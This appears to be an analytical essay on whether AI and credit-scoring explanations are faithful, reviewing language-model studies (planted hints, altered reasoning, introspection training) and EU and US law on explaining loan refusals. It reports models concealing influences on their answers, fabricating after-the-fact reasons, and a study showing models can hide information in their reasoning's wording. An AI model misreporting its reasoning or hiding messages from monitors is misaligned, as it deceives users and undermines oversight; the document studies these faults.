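If people's accounts of themselves are unreliable, as the psychology suggests, that is a reason to check them, and banks already do this with written criteria, second signatures and appeals. It doesn't justify trusting a machine's stated reasons. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human decisions are opaque too, and that critics risk holding algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. This is a good objection to anyone who demands a complete explanation from a machine, because no person can give one. But asking for more tests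 of a program is hardly a double standard, because programs are much easier to test. A bank can run a scorer again without the late payments, as often as it likes, whereas an officer can't forget having met the applicant.

### Before the answer or after it

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), computing each from all the text so far. Suppose the bank replaces its scorer with a language model *M*, which reads an application *x* and writes a decision *y*. The officer then asks for an explanation *e*:

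$$y = M(x), \qquad e = M(x,\ y,\ \text{"why?"})$$

The decision is complete before the explanation begins, so nothing in *e* can affect it. The model could instead write out its reasoning *r* first:

$$r = M(x), \qquad y = M(x,\ r)$$

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and its answer can depend on that reasoning. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call models trained to write long ones reasoning models. A more recent approach trains a model on questions about its own internal numbers, or about how its answers would change, to teach it to describe them.

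In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues put self-explaining models in a separate category from built-in and post hoc explanation. The same weights produce the prediction and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on everything that produced the prediction. But the models learn from explanations that people have written or approved, and people can't see how a model works, so training favours explanations that are convincing over ones that are faithful to the model. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

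### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a study on language models that was similar to the stockings study. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

Later researchers made this into a standard test. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the hint made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

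In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied by type of hint, and hints that relied on a user's opinion had one of the lowest, at 53.9 per cent.

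These figures are rough. Young had previously classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and obtained overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A five-point gap between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference, though a fifty-point gap probably does.

A keyword search also showed that models acknowledged hints in their thinking in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but in their answers in only 28.6 per cent. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress any mention of it. A simpler possibility is that the answers are short and nobody asked the models to list influences. Either way, a letter to a loan applicant based on the answer would usually leave out the cause.

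A planted hint can reveal that an explanation is incomplete, but it can't show that the rest is false, since the written steps may also have been necessary to the answer. A good score on hints also doesn't guarantee much about ordinary questions, which contain no planted text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that such hints sway newer models less often, so the test has fewer and fewer cases to measure.

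### Cutting and altering the reasoning

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same without most of the reasoning, the model probably did not need that reasoning to reach it. The results differed greatly between tasks, so they don't support a single conclusion about a model as a whole. The test can also miss a step's contribution, because the model may be able to work out a deleted step again from the question.

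Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added reasoning instead of removing it. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, using 50 requests whose answers nearly always included one particular item. They then began the model's thinking with a planted sentence telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave a plausible reason, such as pseudo-scientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. Afterwards they asked why the item was missing, and counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason as the model's own.

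| Model | Item listed, nothing planted | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The drop in the first three columns of figures is strong evidence that text in the thinking section can change an answer. But an explicit order to omit Einstein is more forceful than most reasoning, so the drop does not show that a model's own reasoning usually has this much influence.

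The low disclosure rates call for more caution. Hao and colleagues report asking a follow-up question after every run with planted text, so the rates seem to include runs in which the item had stayed on the list and the model had nothing to disclose. Including these runs would lower DeepSeek-R1's figures most. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the instructions also described the thinking section as private and invisible to the user. One of the replies they quote from the main experiment mentions a private section too, so the same instruction may have applied there. A model that follows such an instruction will leave out the planted reason even if it could have reported it.

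They also compared the internal numbers of Qwen3-8B during these replies with directions associated with flattery, malice and dishonesty. The strongest match was with flattery, with a correlation of up to 0.56. This is suggestive, but a polite reply to a question about an omission might produce a similar pattern whatever its cause.

DeepSeek-R1's explanation depended on where the instruction was placed. When the hateful sentence was in the user's message, the model said it had left Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents because the user had asked it to. When the sentence was in the thinking section, the model described the omission there as its own decision, then told the user a new story about themes in American history. The same sentence caused the omission both times, but only the first explanation identified that cause.

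### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also compare a model's account of what it did with its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They used a replacement model, so their account is only as good as the match between that model and the original. In the replacement model, one path estimated the sum while a parallel path worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

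When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Its training text contains many explanations like that and presumably none that describe the two paths. The case therefore illustrates the complaint that models learn to explain from people who can't see inside them.

The stated method was correct arithmetic, and it would have been a faithful explanation if the model had first written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" and then used those words to reach 95. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on what happened in the particular run, so the model's general knowledge of addition isn't enough to show that it is.

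### Explanations that help people predict

Unfaithful examples are easy to collect, but they don't show how often explanations are useful. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. For instance, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the predictor's accuracy, the score is

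$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so NSG is 0.3.

NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, so every model's explanations helped prediction on average. The explanations could not have removed every prediction error, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations achieved an NSG of 35.6 per cent, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8 per cent.

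In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, however, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The stated principle can't have been the whole reason for both choices.

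An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without describing the steps that produced them. "I gave a lot of weight to chest pain" is useful if chest pain affects the model's answers, even if the model based that sentence on medical textbooks. NSG measures whether explanations reveal the pattern in a model's decisions. This is a weaker standard than faithfulness to the model's computation, but it is often what users need.

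### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Nisbett and Bellows compared people's reports about themselves with outsiders' guesses about them. Researchers run the same comparison on language models to look for privileged access, which is information about a model's own workings that the model can use but an outside observer can't.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The GPT-5 models' own explanations scored 35.9 per cent and the substitutes 31.7, so the substitutes provided about 88 per cent of the benefit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the figure was about 95 per cent.

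The remaining advantage could come from rereading the patient's description rather than from looking inward. A model that rereads the description will tend to pick out the same details as before, because the same weights process it. People can do something similar when they guess why they acted by imagining the situation again. The model would have this advantage because it is the same model that made the decision, but it would not need a record of that decision.

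Felix Binder and colleagues introduced a stricter test in 2024. They trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first, then asked both to predict the first model's behaviour in new cases. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict better. They found this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The table gives scores out of 100.

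| Question | Model described | Trained on itself | Different model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change without the hint, and to what? | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Would changing these internal numbers change the answer, and to what? | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| What kind of text activates this internal feature? | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 |

Before the training, Qwen3-8B scored only 8.9 on the question about hints, so it did not already have the ability. After the training, it described itself better than the other model did on all three questions.

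The large gap in the first row may have a simple cause. To predict what Qwen3-8B would have answered without the hint, a model can just answer the question without the hint. Qwen3-8B's own answer is a good guide, and another model's is a worse one. As with the patients, this advantage comes from having the same weights, not from observing a past decision.

Results on the third question suggest that a good explainer needs internal numbers like those of the model it describes, but doesn't have to be that model. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same descriptions of its features, scored 77.0 and 77.1, matching the model itself. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative, scored 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a translator between its internal numbers and those of the 8B model.

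In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no privileged access on more varied questions. They collected odd behaviour from real conversations and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was given a short function that generates random numbers, and it got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

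They turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, then trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on questions about themselves and about each other. The training helped, but each model did as well on questions about the other as the other did on questions about itself. Li and colleagues compared nearly the same two models on hints, so the results probably differ because the tasks do. A model can answer a multiple-choice question again in one step, but working out how a renamed input would affect a long reply is much harder without producing the reply.

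Having access to a model's internal numbers is different from having an explanation of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, tools for reading the internal numbers of the model it was predicting. Its predictions were no better than when it read only the conversation. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered had a report stating that the detail caused the behaviour.

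The clearest evidence for privileged access comes from a test that a model can't pass by repetition. Researchers add a pattern that stands for some concept to the model's internal numbers and ask whether it notices anything unusual. The text is unchanged, so someone reading the conversation can't tell that a pattern was added. Lindsey reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials under the best conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, counts this as the most direct support so far. It also cites a negative result by Song and colleagues, in which models were no better at judging the temperature setting used for their own output than the one used for other models' output. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal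 nor reliable. A success rate of one in five would be too low for a letter explaining a decision to a loan applicant.

### Same weights, later run

Whether a language model's answer to "why?" counts as self-explanation depends on how we count models. If we count by weights, the same model produced both the decision and the explanation. The answer would then count as self-explanation even if the bank opened a new conversation a year later, pasted in the application and the decision, and used the same weights to generate a reason.

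If we count each run of the model as a separate process, the explanation is post hoc and comes from a different process than the one that made the decision. The later run receives the finished decision as part of its input. Any other model could read the same text and offer a reason, as other models did in Mayne and colleagues' experiment.

The later run does have one advantage over an outsider. In a standard language model, the internal numbers at any point in a text depend only on the weights and the text up to that point. When the same weights process the same text again, they therefore recompute the numbers that led to the decision, apart from rounding. In symbols, if *h* is the internal state, θ the weights of the first model and φ those of another, then

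$$h = g_\theta(x, r), \qquad h' = g_\varphi(x, r)$$

and only θ gives back the original *h*. The later run is thus better connected than the speaking half of P.S.'s brain, since the information is there for it to use. Experiments have to show whether it does use it. The connection also fails if anything is missing from the text. Some services remove a model's earlier reasoning before the next message, and a concept that researchers added by hand during the first run will not reappear in the second.

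Counting by weights or by run matters less for reasoning that comes before the answer, because the answer can depend on it. Such reasoning works partly like a bottleneck. But in a strict bottleneck the predictor sees only the explanation, whereas a language model can still read the application while it writes its decision:

$$\text{bottleneck: } y = p(r), \qquad \text{language model: } y = M(x, r)$$

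An applicant's postcode could therefore affect the decision directly, even if the reasoning never mentions it. A hint can change an answer in the same way, without appearing in the chain of thought. Qing Lyu and colleagues prevented this direct influence with a design they call Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates the question into a short program and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program shows exactly how its steps led to the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. The design suits only questions that can be expressed as a program.

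Information can still leak after the direct route is closed. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed that language models can learn to hide information in the wording of their reasoning, where people would not notice it. A choice between "fairly high debt" and "rather high debt" could carry hidden information in the same way as the debt ratings of 0.81 and 0.89.

| Text | Written by the same weights? | Written before the answer, in the same run? | Can the answer depend on it? |
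|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not only on it |
| Reply to "why?" | Yes | No | No |
| Description by a model trained to explain itself | Not exactly | No | No |
| Another model's explanation | No | No | No |

The third row is marked "not exactly" because training a model to explain itself changes its weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so their explainer is, strictly speaking, a different model with the same origin. They also suggest training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. That would give language models something like the benefit that Cushman claims for people, but it would not make an explanation of an earlier decision any truer.

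Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined what happens when the trained copy has to explain itself instead of the original. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own earlier behaviour, such as "the answer would change from A to B without the hint", and penalized it for departing from that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed a little, so some of the old explanations were no longer true of the new model. In the cases where the two differed, the new model's explanations fitted its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for questions with hints, 82 per cent for moral judgments and 63 per cent for refusals, even though it had been trained on explanations of the old behaviour.

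Guo and colleagues also found a sign that the explanations and the answers shared some internal steps. When they replaced internal numbers at various points in the network, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and that model's explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. A bank that trained its language model without the penalty could therefore get accurate reasons for decisions the model's predecessor would have made. To check for this, the bank would have to test the explanations against the version now deciding on loans.

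## Where do laws draw the line around a model and its explanation?

When a bank refuses a loan because of a program's score, some of its legal duties depend on what counts as the model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives different duties to suppliers of AI models, suppliers of AI systems and organisations that use those systems. EU data-protection law and American credit law require the reasons behind a decision and hardly use these categories.

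### Who must explain what under the AI Act

Recital 97 of the Act, which Sun and colleagues quote, holds that AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. (A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty itself.)

The EU AI Act's duties to explain apply to systems. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness, so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system's output significantly harms them. For example, a bank that used one in refusing someone a loan would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already gave the applicant that right.

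Neither article requires a built-in explanation. An attached explainer and a bottleneck both belong to the system, so a seller gains nothing under Article 13 by packing an explainer into the model's file. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024) quotes a stricter draft of Article 13 that the European Parliament proposed in 2023. It would have required providers to use all available technical means to make the output interpretable. The final text returned almost to the 2021 wording.

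The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The delay covers the chapter containing Article 13. Article 86 is in another chapter but applies only to high-risk systems, so lawyers can argue about whether it already binds a bank.

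A bank can also become a provider itself, because Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. Substantial modifications include changes that the original provider did not plan for and that affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, such as Article 13. Suppose the bank swaps the explainer that came with its scorer for LIME. The predictor and its scores stay the same, but loan officers now interpret the scores with a different tool, so the bank may have substantially modified the system.

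### When a modified model becomes a new one

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document each model and give information to companies that build on it. A bank that retrains a language model to assess applications or explain its own answers therefore needs to know whether it has become the provider of a new model.

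The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 answer with a rule of thumb about computing power:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the bank becomes a provider once its own training takes more than 10²⁴. A bank that used 10²⁰ calculations would be far below the threshold, whether it trained a side branch on frozen weights or used joint training, even though joint training can make earlier explanations false.

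Sun and colleagues object that computing power is a poor measure of change, because a little retraining can remove a model's safety restrictions while a lot may alter its behaviour only slightly. They add that the guidelines never clearly define an AI model, which makes it hard to say what somebody has modified. They discuss a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to measure how far the model's behaviour has changed, and another by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by type. Hacker and Holweg count a new system prompt as insubstantial and training on human feedback as substantial.

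A behavioural measure is the most useful of the three for explanations, because a change in the answers is a reason to recheck the old explanations. But someone still has to choose which behaviour to measure. Adding a frozen side branch changes the printed reasons in every refusal letter but none of the bank's decisions, so it counts as a change only if the measure includes the printed reasons.

### How the OECD merged the model and the system

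Sun and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the OECD, whose definition of an AI system the AI Act largely follows. In 2019, the OECD defined a model as an "actionable representation" of all or part of a system's environment. A loan scorer's model would be something like a description of how borrowers behave. The OECD used a separate term, "operational logic", for the step that turned an input into a recommendation. A system also needed some means of acting on the world, so on a strict reading a credit-scoring program was not a system until bank staff acted on its scores.

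In 2022, the OECD merged the operational logic into the model to simplify its framework. Its new diagram put "AI model" where "operational logic" had been, but its text still defined a model as a representation. The diagram also showed the system's inputs going straight into the model and the system's outputs coming straight out. It therefore had no obvious place for programs that prepare the data, or for programs that process the score afterwards, such as an attached explainer.

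Sun and colleagues drew their criteria from the OECD's 2024 memorandum, in which they found five different accounts of a model, including a representation and any function from inputs to outputs. If any such function is a model, a side branch could be a model in its own right, because it computes a reason from an application. The OECD acknowledged that people interpret "model" differently, and said that its definition of a system deliberately left questions of liability aside. That was reasonable for a non-binding document, but under the AI Act, the same terms determine who has which duties.

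### A dispute about a chatbot

In September 2025, a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The app ran on another company's language model, charged for subscriptions and, the court found, routinely generated sexually explicit text. The developers argued that the ability to write such text was inherent in the language model and that their app merely exposed it. The court instead treated what they had added (the system prompts, the safety settings and the design of the conversations) as evidence that they had meant to elicit explicit conversations and keep them going. The developers appealed.

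Sun and colleagues say their own definitions lead to the same result, because the developers changed parts of the system outside the model. However, the boundary does not seem to have decided the case. The developers explained why explicit text was possible, whereas the court wanted to know why this app produced it so regularly, so they could have agreed on where the model ended and still disagreed. If the developers had retrained the model to write explicit text, the change would have been inside the model, but they would hardly have been less responsible.

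The boundary mattered more for Clearview AI, an American company that identifies people by comparing a photograph with a database. By 2024, it had collected over 50 billion facial images and converted them into lists of numbers for matching. In a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview accepted limits on who could use the database but could still sell its recognition algorithm without the database. This remedy depended on treating the two as separable. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia held that the stored numbers were themselves biometric data, linked to identifiable people.

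### The procedure actually applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. A credit agency once seemed able to avoid this rule by saying that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the judgment, reports that the lender relied heavily on the score and that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court therefore treated calculating the score as a decision rather than as preparation for one. The agency kept its duties even though the work was divided between two companies. Similarly, a bottleneck's ratings don't become post hoc when the bottleneck is divided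 into two programs.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. Yet its profiling had classed CK as not creditworthy. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that the firm's information was false.

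The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. The explanation must let the person understand which personal data the firm used, and complex calculations don't excuse a firm from giving one. If the real profiling differed from the equal-weighting account, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the actual result came about. Under the judgment, a false account of the scorer is legally inadequate even if it sounds plausible, though the court doesn't use the word "faithfulness".

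An accurate explanation can also be inadequate. An expert in the Austrian case had listed the mathematical formula among the things the firm should disclose at a minimum. The CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A bank whose model is a weighted sum of 200 terms has a fully built-in explanation, but it would not meet its duty by just sending the applicant the sum.

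A counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation. The CJEU said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That passage does not require the firm to work out the counterfactual before or during the decision. A bank could therefore produce one after a complaint, provided it has kept the original data and the scorer that refused the applicant, and the counterfactual is true of that scorer. However, the ruling allows the court to accept a counterfactual without requiring it to, and a counterfactual about debt alone may not show which other data the bank used.

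This makes the phrase "actually applied" less demanding than it sounds. A counterfactual depends only on what score the scorer gives each input, so it can't describe the steps that produced the score. The CJEU seems to require an account of the scorer that was actually used, but not necessarily of its internal workings.

Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) says it is unclear what firms with black-box models must provide, and that local or counterfactual explanations may be expensive and still approximate. That is a fair description of LIME, but a bank can easily check a particular counterfactual by running it through its scoring model, though finding the counterfactual that would help the applicant most is harder.

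The applicant doesn't always get to check the explanation. A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not have a general rule putting trade secrets ahead of the applicant's access.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require creditors to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

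The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods of choosing the reasons when a scoring system is used, but does not require any particular method. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons, as these invented figures show.

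| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| Late payments | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 | 12 | 9 |

The applicant is furthest behind on debt, by 8 points, when compared with those who just passed, and furthest behind on late payments, by 12 points, when compared with everyone. Both statements are true of the scorer, and the law accepts either comparison. But both comparisons require a scorer that awards points for each factor. A neural network doesn't, so a lender who uses one needs an explainer to divide the score among the factors.

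In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that their reasons had to be accurate and that a program too opaque to understand was no defence. An endnote added that post hoc explanation methods only approximate models, so lenders who used them had to be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations. The WBK Firm, a law firm, concluded in its summary, *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, that lenders risked breaking the law if they used algorithms for which they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons.

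The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* list still included it in June 2026. The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The Act and Regulation B did not change, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. But they no longer have the agency's guidance on how that duty applies to post hoc explainers, although NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

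### Should the law forbid post hoc explanations?

Witzel and colleagues call for stricter rules in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They call post hoc explanations "guestimates" and ask policymakers to set "no-go" zones for them in high-impact uses. They name finance, health care and criminal justice as areas where mandatory standards may be justified.

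Some of their criticisms are sound. They note that SHAP can spread the importance of one underlying factor over many similar inputs. If ten measures of debt each receive 3 points and late payments receive 20, a letter listing only the largest item will give late payments as the reason, although debt contributed 30 points in total. They also say that post hoc explanations can change completely after small changes to the data or the model, and that bias in a black box may go undetected.

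These problems do not justify a ban on all post hoc explanations. In their own comparison, Witzel and colleagues class permutation importance and gradient-based methods as post hoc but rate both as "sound", meaning correct and truthful. They rate counterfactuals as unsound, although a bank can check each one exactly.

They prefer a technique called Fiins, which usually picks three to seven important inputs before anyone trains the final model. They argue that any model trained on those inputs is interpretable, whatever algorithm it uses. Yet the bank's loan scorer has only four inputs, and knowing them doesn't explain how a neural network combines them. All three authors work for PolyML, a company that stands to benefit from demand for Fiins.

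The opposing view is that the law should require accurate reasons but not prescribe a method. Sun and colleagues recommend that legal definitions describe what a technology does rather than how it works, because methods change quickly. A ban on post hoc explanations would also need a definition of "post hoc". If it meant "produced after training", the ban would cover the true counterfactuals that the CJEU is willing to accept. If it meant "produced by a separate model", a seller could avoid the ban by training a side branch together with the predictor, even though the branch's reasons would still not affect the score.

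An inspector can often check compliance with a rule about wiring by reading the program, but inaccurate reasons are harder to catch. CK, who had been refused a €10 phone contract, won a ruling against Dun & Bradstreet in an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025. Most people would have given up long before then. The CFPB's 2022 approach is therefore better than either a ban or a duty of accuracy alone. It let lenders choose the explainer but expected them to be able to validate its results, so applicants would not have to prove that a reason was false.

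### Which rules depend on the wiring

| Rule | Position at the end of 2026 | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies | Whether training has produced a new model |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Delayed to December 2027 | Whether users can interpret the system's output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Open to argument | The system's role in the decision |
| GDPR, right to an explanation | Applies | Whether the explanation is intelligible and true of the procedure applied |
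| Regulation B | Applies | Whether the reasons are specific and relate to what the lender scored |
| CFPB circular of 2022 | Withdrawn | Whether the lender can validate a post hoc explanation |
| Witzel and colleagues' "no-go" zones | Proposal only | Whether the explanation is post hoc |

Only the last row would treat an explanation differently just because it was post hoc. The rules on general-purpose models depend on what someone did to the weights, but they govern documentation and safety, not the reasons given to an applicant. Under the GDPR and Regulation B, a true reason from an attached explainer is better than a false one from a bottleneck with leaky ratings.

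How the reasons are produced still affects how easily a lender can defend them. A lender that uses a short points table can show the authority the applicant's points and the arithmetic. If the reasons come from a side branch, the lender needs other evidence that they match what produced the score.

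## How can a claim that a system is explainable be tested?

A lender whose reasons come from a side branch has to show that those reasons match what produced its scores. The claim "our system is explainable" is too vague to test, because no result would count against it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, since an explanation that can't fail would fit almost anything. So the lender must say in advance what its explanations are about and what would make one wrong.

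### What the claim should state

A testable claim has five parts:

- The explanandum. "Why did this application score 0.9?" and "Why did the bank refuse it?" can have different answers.
- The boundary. The bank might count everything between the application and the score as the predictor, but not the program that writes the letter.
- The wiring. An attached explainer, a side branch, a bottleneck and a readable model allow different tests.
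- The provenance. An explanation may draw on the predictor's weights, on its answers to altered applications, or on reasons that people wrote for other loans.
- The audience. A regulator looking for discrimination needs different information from an applicant who is deciding whether to pay off a debt.

Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023), in *What's Your Use Case?*, similarly divide the aim of describing a network's mechanisms into smaller claims, each with its own evaluation method. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, compared fifteen surveys and sorted their criteria into three groups: those about the model, such as its accuracy; those about the explanation, such as its fidelity to the model; and those about the user, such as whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. A good result in one group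 doesn't make up for a missing result in another.

Popular explanation methods can leave it unclear even what is being explained. Suppose a scorer uses only the applicant's postcode, and adds 0.7 for an area with many defaults. Half of all applicants live in such an area, and half have heavy debts. Of those with heavy debts, 80 per cent live in such an area, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. An applicant with both features scores 0.35 above the average. One version of SHAP varies debt and postcode independently, and attributes the whole 0.35 to the postcode and nothing to debt. Another version preserves the correlation, so learning about the debt raises the expected score. It attributes 0.105 to debt and 0.245 to the postcode.

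The two versions answer different questions, though researchers have argued about which is right. The first describes what the scorer uses, and the second describes what each detail reveals about the likely score. If a bank reports "SHAP values" without saying which version it used, readers can't tell which of these it is explaining.

### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose the bank's scorer computes

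$$s = 0.2d + 0.7z$$

where *d* is 1 for heavy debt, *z* is 1 for a postcode in an area with many defaults, and each is otherwise 0. The bank refuses any application that scores 0.5 or more. An applicant with *d* = 1 and *z* = 1 scores 0.9, so the bank refuses the loan.

In one version of the product, a side branch gives "debt" as the reason for the refusal. To test this, the bank sets *d* to 0 and runs the scorer again. The score is 0.7, which is still a refusal. Setting *z* to 0 instead gives 0.2, and the bank would approve the loan. Debt is therefore not the reason for the refusal. But it did raise the score by 0.2, so whether the branch is right depends on whether it is meant to explain the refusal or the score.

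A second version uses a bottleneck with a single unit labelled "debt". The unit's value is the score, which for this applicant is 0.9. If the bank lowers the unit to 0.2 by hand, the decision changes to an approval, so the unit does drive the decision. But its label is false. Clearing the debt lowers the unit only to 0.7, whereas changing the postcode lowers it to 0.2. A true measure of debt wouldn't respond to the postcode at all, so this is an extreme case of leakage.

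In a third version, an attached explainer runs the scorer on all four combinations of *d* and *z*, gets 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It recovers the weights 0.2 and 0.7 exactly.

| Explanation | What it gives as the reason | Does the decision depend on it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side branch | Debt | No | No |
| Bottleneck unit | Debt, 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Surrogate | Debt 0.2, postcode 0.7 | No | Yes |

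Removing the explainer would not distinguish the true explanation from the false ones, because the bank could delete either the side branch or the surrogate without changing any score.

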